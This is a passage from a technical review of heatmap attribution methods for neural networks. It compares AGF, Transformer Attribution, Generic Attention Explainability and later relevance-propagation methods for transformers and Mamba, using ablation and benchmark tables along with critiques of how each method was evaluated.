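|---|---|
| Full method | 38.9 |
| Absolute influence **C** alone, no residual | 38.2 |
| Without the input-agnostic influence **A** | 34.6 |
| Without the factorization of activations | 37.5 |
| Without the factorization of gradients | 37.1 |
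| Without the activation-times-gradient map **M** | 37.2 |
| Without the sigmoid that corrects for saliency bias | 37.5 |
| Grad-CAM in place of the whole residual | 37.1 |

Adding the whole residual to **C** raises the score by only 0.7 points. Removing any one part of the residual does more damage than removing all of it, so the parts seem to work only in combination. Dropping **A**, the simplest term, which ignores the activations, causes by far the largest loss, 4.3 points. Removing just one of the two factorizations that give the method its name lowers the score by 1.4 or 1.8 points, depending on which is removed, and the paper doesn't test removing both.

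These numbers are weak evidence of what makes AGF class-specific. A method can do well on the predicted class without being class-specific at all, as RAP's 38.7 shows. Repeating the ablation for the true class, or on images with two objects, would have been far more informative about the factorization and the sigmoid.

### Later tests by other researchers

AGF's results in later comparisons are more mixed. Hong, Nam and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-Segmentation test in *Towards Better Visualizing the Decision Basis of Networks* (2023). On VGG-19, AGF's pixel accuracy was 77.9 percent, below 78.6 for RAP and 79.3 for RSP, a class-specific successor to RAP. Its mAP of 74.0 was just above RAP's 73.5 but well below FullGrad's 78.9. On ResNet-50, AGF scored highest on both measures, with a pixel accuracy of 80.4 percent and an mAP of 75.8.

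FullGrad's mAP was only 70.6 in the original paper. The eight-point difference for the same method on the same dataset is larger than AGF's lead over RAP in any column of the main table, so implementation details matter at least as much as the choice among the leading methods.

Hong and colleagues also improved AGF's results without changing the method itself. They cut each image into 36 overlapping patches, enlarged them, explained each one separately, and combined the maps with weights based on the network's confidence in the class. This raised AGF's pixel accuracy to 79.4 on VGG-19 and 82.6 on ResNet-50, so a single pass seems to miss some of the object.

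AGF did worse in the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest-scored pixel falls on the object. Nam and Lee ran it for every labeled class in PASCAL VOC 2007. On VGG-16, AGF hit 82.4 percent of the time and Grad-CAM 86.6. On ResNet-50, AGF managed only 64.5 percent against Grad-CAM's 90.3. Always pointing at the center of the picture scores 69.6 percent on this dataset, according to Hong and colleagues, so AGF did worse than a rule that ignores the image. (On the subset of difficult images, it beat the center rule by 50.7 to 42.4.)

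The pointing game depends on a single pixel, which is a harsh test for a method designed to cover whole objects. On VGG-16, AGF's positive region also covered only 28 percent of the image, compared with 70 percent for Grad-CAM's. But neither point explains AGF's sharp drop on ResNet-50, where a contrastive version of LRP reached 85.2 percent.

This is hard to reconcile with AGF's first place on ResNet-50 in the segmentation retest. The classifiers differed, since Nam and Lee's networks were trained on VOC labels rather than ImageNet labels. ResNets also complicate relevance propagation because they add the input of a block of layers to its output, so a method has to decide how to divide relevance between the two routes. Otsuki (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, still described the proper use of LRP on these networks as limited. The AGF paper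 gives rules for convolutional and fully connected layers but none for these additions.

Neither retest is fully independent. Nam and Lee wrote the RAP paper with Gur and Wolf. The researchers used both retests to promote their own new methods, and they also developed RSP. No evaluation of AGF by a group without such a stake seems to have appeared. *EVO-LRP* lists AGF among existing methods but compares its method with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and basic LRP. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) uses five standard baselines, all gradient methods or versions of Grad-CAM.

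AGF has had some practical use, though this doesn't test how well it works. *A deep learning model using hyperspectral image for EUS‐FNA cytology diagnosis* used it to display suspicious areas in images of pancreatic cells. The paper describes a class activation map from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, which sounds closer to Grad-CAM than to a method that traces attribution back to the pixels.

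### Networks trained without labels

Gur and colleagues tested AGF on three self-supervised networks. SeLa sorts images into clusters of equal size and trains a network to predict each image's cluster. SCAN trains a network to put each image in the same cluster as its nearest neighbors. RotNet trains a network to predict how far an image has been rotated. SeLa and SCAN used ResNet-50, and RotNet used AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers.

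For SeLa and SCAN, the group repeated the negative perturbation test with maps for the predicted output of the training task. They compared AGF with RAP and tried three ways of handling the image's nearest neighbor:

| Network | Method | Neighbor subtracted | Neighbor added | No neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa | AGF | 37.8 | 37.4 | 36.9 |
| SeLa | RAP | 37.2 | 36.3 | 34.5 |
| SCAN | AGF | 38.1 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
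| SCAN | RAP | 37.4 | 36.8 | 34.8 |

AGF performs best in every comparison. Its lead over RAP shrinks from more than two points without the neighbor to 0.6 or 0.7 with the full procedure, because subtracting the neighbor helps RAP much more than it helps AGF.

Addition, shown in the middle column, delivers more than half of the improvement in all four rows, including 0.9 of the 1.1 points for AGF on SCAN. This conflicts with the stated reason for subtracting, because addition should bring out what the two images share, not what is unique to one of them. Most of the benefit must therefore come from something other than removing shared features, which the paper does not identify.

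AGF also outlined objects better than the baselines on SeLa and SCAN, by both pixel accuracy and mAP. On RotNet its mAP was considerably higher, but its pixel accuracy was slightly lower.

For RotNet, the group also trained a linear classifier on top of each AlexNet layer and used AGF to explain its output. Maps from early layers showed patterns like edges, and maps from deeper layers showed more complex shapes. Segmentation scores rose with depth, which matches earlier findings that a linear classifier does better on the deeper layers of this network.

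However, those linear classifiers learned from human labels, so the result shows that RotNet's features make objects easy to locate once someone supplies the classes, not that the network separates objects by itself. The classifier's training objective may also matter, as it did for LRP in Gairola and colleagues' mosaic test. The paper doesn't include a useful control, an untrained AlexNet with the same classifiers.

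Gur and colleagues say that, as far as they know, they were the first to apply explanation methods to self-supervised networks and to show that these networks implicitly learn to segment objects. The first claim needs qualifying, because Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, who introduced the rotation task in 2018, had already published maps of where their network's activations were strongest, often on heads and eyes. Those maps do not explain a particular output, so AGF may still have been the first method to do that for a self-supervised network.

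The second part has held up well, mostly because of other work. In April 2021, four months after the AGF paper, Caron and colleagues presented DINO, a way of training vision transformers without labels. Their network's attention maps outlined objects more clearly than those of a transformer trained with labels, without a classifier or a separate explanation method.

Later methods also explain networks without relying on the training task's output. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) take the network's whole feature vector $f(x)$ for an image $x$ and define the score $g(\tilde{x}) = f(x)\cdot f(\tilde{x})$, which measures how closely the features of an altered image $\tilde{x}$ match the original's. They then apply an ordinary heatmap method to that score, so the map covers all the features the network has encoded for the image. AGF explains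 a single output, which for RotNet's own task is an angle of rotation.

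## What did the group carry over to transformers?

Two weeks after AGF, Gur, Wolf and Hila Chefer posted a heatmap method for transformers, which later papers call Transformer Attribution. They kept AGF's aim of class-specific maps and its idea of combining relevance with gradients, but not its factorization. In 2021 the three also dropped relevance propagation, and Chefer and Wolf returned to it in 2025.

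A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a vector called a token. It adds a classification token, which doesn't represent any part of the image. The network computes its class scores from this token at the end. In each block of layers, every token takes in information from the others, and an attention map records how much. Row $i$ of the map lists the weights that token $i$ gives to all the tokens, and each row sums to 1. A block has several such maps, one for each of its parallel "heads".

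The classification token's row in an attention map has one weight per patch, so it can serve as a simple heatmap. Rollout, a method from 2020, averages the attention maps over the heads and multiplies the results across the blocks. Both kinds of heatmap are the same for every class, because attention weights don't depend on which class the user asks about. These heatmaps also leave out everything a transformer computes outside its attention maps.

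### Why the older rules broke down

LRP's positive rule assumes that activations are never negative. Transformers use functions such as GELU, which let some negative values through. Chefer and colleagues therefore use the sign of activation times weight to decide which inputs receive relevance. An activation of −1 with a weight of −2 contributes +2 and receives a share, but with a weight of 2 it contributes −2 and receives nothing.

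Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, cause a different problem, in which individual relevance scores can explode even though their total obeys the conservation rule. When a network adds $u$ and $v$, the generic rule gives them the fractions $u/(u+v)$ and $v/(u+v)$ of the relevance. The paper's example is $u = e^a$ and $v = 1-e^a$, which always add up to 1. If $a$ is 5 and the sum holds one unit of relevance, $u$ receives 148.4 and $v$ receives −147.4, which still total 1.

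Matrix multiplication breaks the conservation rule. An attention head multiplies its attention weights by "values", another set of numbers computed from the tokens, and the generic rule assigns a product's full relevance to each factor. If the product 0.5 × 4 = 2 has one unit of relevance, the rule passes one unit to the 0.5 and another to the 4, which doubles the total.

Chefer and colleagues repair both operations by rescaling. Let $S$ be the total relevance coming in, and $S_u$ and $S_v$ the totals that the generic rule assigns to the two inputs. Then

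$$\bar{R}^u_j = R^u_j \cdot \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\cdot\frac{S}{S_u}$$

and likewise for $v$. In the skip-connection example, $u$ now receives 0.502 and $v$ receives 0.498.

This limits the total for each input, but not the individual scores. Suppose $u$ has two entries, $e^a$ and $1-e^a$, and $v$ has the same two in the opposite order. With one unit of relevance on each output, both inputs have a total of 1, so the rescaling leaves the scores at 148.4 and −147.4.

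### Relevance times gradient

For each attention map, the method computes two more maps of the same size: its relevance $R$ and the gradient of the chosen class's score. With $\alpha_h^{(b)}$ for the attention map of head $h$ in block $b$, $H$ for the number of heads and $B$ for the number of blocks,

$$\bar{\alpha}^{(b)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\nabla \alpha_h^{(b)} \odot R_h^{(b)}\right)^+, \qquad \mathbf{E} = \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}\,\bar{\alpha}^{(2)}\cdots\bar{\alpha}^{(B)}$$

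Suppose the link from the classification token to one patch has gradient 2 and relevance 0.3 in one head, and gradient −1 and relevance 0.5 in another. The products are 0.6 and −0.5. The method sets the negative product to zero and averages over the two heads, which gives 0.3. The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection, through which each token keeps its own information.

Multiplying the blocks' matrices adds up the contributions of all routes from a patch to the classification token. If a patch has a link of 0.2 to a second patch in one block, and the second patch has a link of 0.3 to the classification token in the next, that route adds 0.06 to the first patch's score. The method stretches the classification token's row of $\mathbf{E}$ to the size of the image to produce the heatmap.

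Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on ViT-Base with the negative perturbation and segmentation tests that the group had used for AGF. They added the positive perturbation test, which masks the most relevant pixels first. A good map makes accuracy fall quickly, so a lower score is better. The perturbation scores below are for the true class:

| Method | Negative perturbation | Positive perturbation | Segmentation pixel accuracy | Segmentation mAP |
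|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 55.04 | 16.04 | 79.70 | 86.03 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 | 73.54 | 84.76 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 19.64 | 76.31 | 84.67 |
| LRP | 43.49 | 41.93 | 51.09 | 55.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 42.02 | 33.56 | 64.44 | 71.60 |

Rollout produces the same map for every class, so its predicted-class scores apply. Partial LRP comes from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which used relevance to rank attention heads and did not propagate it all the way to the input.

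Transformer Attribution beats LRP and Grad-CAM by wide margins, but these were weak baselines on a transformer. Rollout beats both in every column without using the class. Transformer Attribution leads the best other method in each column by 1.9, 3.6, 3.4 and 1.3 points.

The evidence that Transformer Attribution's maps are class-specific is a little better than it was for AGF. Switching from the predicted class to the true class improved Transformer Attribution by 0.9 points on the negative test and 1.0 on the positive test, while Grad-CAM improved by 0.5 on each. In AGF's tests, Grad-CAM gained more than AGF from the same switch.

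Replacing the gradient with the attention map lowered segmentation accuracy from 79.70 to 77.66. For the predicted class, both perturbation scores worsened, the negative from 54.16 to 52.88 and the positive from 17.03 to 18.23. So gradients help, but the method still works fairly well without them. Using only the block nearest the output did about as well, with a segmentation accuracy of 78.32. As with AGF, the group ran its perturbation ablations only for the predicted class. The paper also has no ablation that removes relevance, which turned out to be the more interesting test.

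### What stayed and what went

| | AGF | Transformer Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Passing relevance down | Generic rule, with absolute values | Same generic rule, positive contributions only |
| Starting relevance | Softmax gradient that contrasts the classes | 1 for the chosen class, 0 for the others |
| Gradients | Added to relevance, layer by layer | Multiplied by relevance at each attention map |
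| Factorization into foreground and background | Yes | No |
| Input-agnostic term | Yes | No |
| Keeping the total constant | Uniform shift | Rescaling of the two inputs |
| Heatmap | Positive and negative, one value per pixel | Never negative, one value per patch |

The group also kept much of the test protocol, including the comparison of predicted-class and true-class scores, but not PASCAL VOC, which was AGF's best test of class-specificity.

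Chefer and colleagues cite AGF only once, in a list of attribution methods that also includes RAP and DeepLIFT, and don't say that they built on it. The shared authors, notation, tests and concern with saliency bias suggest that they did, but this is an inference. They don't explain why they left out the factorization, which could probably run on a ViT, since each patch token has both a feature vector and a position in the image.

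### Dropping relevance propagation

Transformer Attribution covers only self-attention, where tokens draw on others in the same sequence. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) extended the approach to models where one set of tokens draws on another. In LXMERT, which answers questions about pictures, words and image regions draw on each other. In DETR, an object detector, an encoder processes the image and a decoder uses a set of "queries" to find objects in it.

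The new method, which others call Generic Attention Explainability (GAE), puts the attention map where the relevance used to be:

$$\bar{\alpha} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\nabla \alpha_h \odot \alpha_h\right)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{\alpha} R$$

$R$ is now a running total that starts as the identity matrix. Since $R + \bar{\alpha}R = (I+\bar{\alpha})R$, a model with only self-attention gets the same product across blocks as before. For LXMERT, GAE also keeps a table of scores between words and image regions, which starts at zero because the two have not yet mixed. Whenever words attend to image regions, GAE adds the new links to the table, spread over the tokens already mixed into each word and region.

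What remains is close to AGF's activation-times-gradient map $\mathbf{M}$, except that GAE has heads instead of channels and removes the negative values before averaging.

On ViT-Base, losing relevance made little difference. For the true class, GAE scored 55.67 on the negative test, slightly better than Transformer Attribution's 55.04, and 16.72 on the positive test, slightly worse than 16.04. The group also tested LXMERT on 10,000 questions, removing either image regions or words:

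| Method | Image regions, negative | Image regions, positive | Words, negative | Words, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |
| GAE with relevance put back | 62.41 | 51.10 | 48.25 | 21.68 |
| Transformer Attribution | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 |

LRP relevance never helped here, and Chefer and colleagues advised dropping it because LRP requires special code for every layer of a network. GAE needs only the attention maps and their gradients.

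GAE's largest lead came on DETR, where the group turned heatmaps into outlines of the detected objects. GAE's average precision was 13.1, against 7.2 for Transformer Attribution. The test was lenient because it left out small objects and accepted an overlap of 0.2 with the true outline instead of the usual 0.5. The result is also weak evidence about relevance, because Transformer Attribution had no rule for a decoder that draws on an encoder, and the group had to adapt it by using only the last attention map there.

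CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches an image, appears in the paper only as motivation. Applying GAE to it is simple because CLIP processes the image and the caption separately and compares them only at the end. The match score replaces the class score, and its gradients with respect to the image encoder's attention maps give a heatmap for the caption. The user can therefore get a heatmap for any phrase, not just a class from a fixed list. The same calculation in the text encoder scores the words. The group later added a CLIP example to its public code, but the paper has no perturbation or segmentation scores for these heatmaps.

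### Attention maps for networks without attention

The group later took the attention-times-gradient approach to Mamba, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a running state. Mamba has no explicit attention maps, but Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived equivalent ones. Substituting each step into the next turns every output into a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

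$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\right) B_j$$

$B_j$ sets how input $j$ enters the state, $A_k$ sets how much of the state is kept at step $k$, and $C_i$ sets how output $i$ is computed from the state. All three depend on the input, as attention weights do.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf started from the formula for Transformer Attribution but replaced its relevance with these hidden attention maps, because this gave better heatmaps. Their method reached 74.72 percent segmentation accuracy on a small vision Mamba. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, then included other parts of each Mamba block, such as a short convolution and a gate that scales the output. Segmentation accuracy rose to 79.60 percent, the negative score rose from 39.6 to 51.3, and the positive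 score, for which lower is better, fell from 16.6 to 11.4. They also derived attention maps for two other networks, RWKV and Griffin. Both papers cite AGF as a precedent for their segmentation tests, but neither uses its factorization.

### How relevance propagation came back

Ali and Wolf had already returned to relevance propagation in 2022, with a team that included Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller, two of LRP's inventors. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) analyzed Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by its gradient and is equivalent to a simple form of LRP. They found that two parts of a transformer break the conservation rule.

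LayerNorm rescales a token's numbers to a standard spread, so doubling all the inputs leaves the output almost unchanged, and gradient-based attribution assigns the inputs almost no relevance. Only a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$ of the relevance passes through, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of one millionth, that fraction is about one millionth. Attention heads are also a problem, because tokens affect the output both through their content and through the attention weights they help determine. The remedy is to treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's scaling factor as constants during the backward pass, which takes only small changes to the code.

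This theory doesn't directly concern either 2021 method, but the experiments include GAE. The new rules beat GAE on all nine datasets, in tests that add the most relevant inputs first or remove the least relevant first. On film reviews, the new rules scored 0.939 in the first test and GAE scored 0.872 (higher is better). Plain Gradient × Input scored 0.920, so repairing conservation accounts for less than a third of the lead over GAE. Most of the datasets were text, and none consisted of ordinary photographs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) also reports that early implementations did not pass relevance through the feed-forward layers in each block.

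The most direct criticism of the 2021 rules came from Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin. In *AttnLRP* (2024), they object to how Transformer Attribution handles softmax, the function that produces attention weights. The method passes each output's relevance unchanged to the matching input. But softmax gives a positive output even for an input of zero, so that input can receive relevance. The rule for the layer below then divides by that zero, or by a tiny constant in its place. In one language-model example, this softmax rule produced relevance scores of up to $10^{15}$, whereas AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. They also note that the rescaling after matrix multiplication does not follow from LRP's underlying theory.

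Because of this instability, they left Transformer Attribution out of their benchmark. The method's ViT scores show that it can still work in practice, but its calculation may be unstable on other networks. They criticized GAE for ignoring evidence against a class, producing coarse maps with checkerboard patterns, and being unable to explain neurons outside the attention maps.

AttnLRP lets part of the relevance at a softmax drain into a constant term, and splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. The benchmark measures the area between two curves, one for removing the most relevant inputs first and one for removing the least relevant first, so higher is better:

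| Method | ViT, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| Rules of Ali and colleagues (2022) | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| The same, with the γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| GAE | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |

On images, nearly all of AttnLRP's advantage comes from the γ-rule, an older LRP rule that reduces noise by giving more weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. The new treatment of attention adds only 0.13 points. At its extreme setting, the γ-rule becomes LRP's positive rule, which Sixt and colleagues proved loses class information. The benchmark tracks the predicted output, so it would not reveal such a loss. GAE also beats the 2022 rules on ImageNet and next-word prediction, which contradicts the report by Ali's team that those rules won every comparison.

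*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) still uses Transformer Attribution's formula but restricts relevance to the heads that seem to matter most.

Chefer and Wolf returned to relevance propagation in 2025 with Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish et al. (2025) argue that all earlier LRP rules for transformers, including the group's own, overlook position. A transformer has no built-in representation of token order, so many models add a position vector to each token's content. If the content contributes 3 and the position 1 to a number that holds 8 units of relevance, the position should receive 2 units. Earlier methods left that share out of the heatmap. Bakish and colleagues add it back and use AttnLRP's rules for everything else.

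They tested this on three sizes of DeiT, a version of ViT. For the predicted class, its negative perturbation scores averaged about 4 points higher than AttnLRP's. On the positive perturbation test, it did worse in three of six comparisons, by up to 1.2 points. Segmentation accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

But the new maps may outline objects less well than the 2021 ones. Bakish and colleagues report a segmentation accuracy of 73.1 percent on the small DeiT, while Ali and colleagues report 79.3 percent for Transformer Attribution on a small ViT in their Mamba paper. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two papers may have used different thresholds to turn heatmaps into outlines. If the difference is real, the return to LRP has made the maps better at showing what drives the prediction, but worse at covering the whole object, which was AGF's original goal.

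Researchers are still developing relevance propagation for transformers, mostly outside the Tel Aviv group. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) automates it by using the graph of basic operations that software records as a network runs, so each architecture doesn't need new code. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with the more direct approach of removing one input at a time. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a simplified form of AttnLRP to estimate how strongly each input affects a model's forecast.
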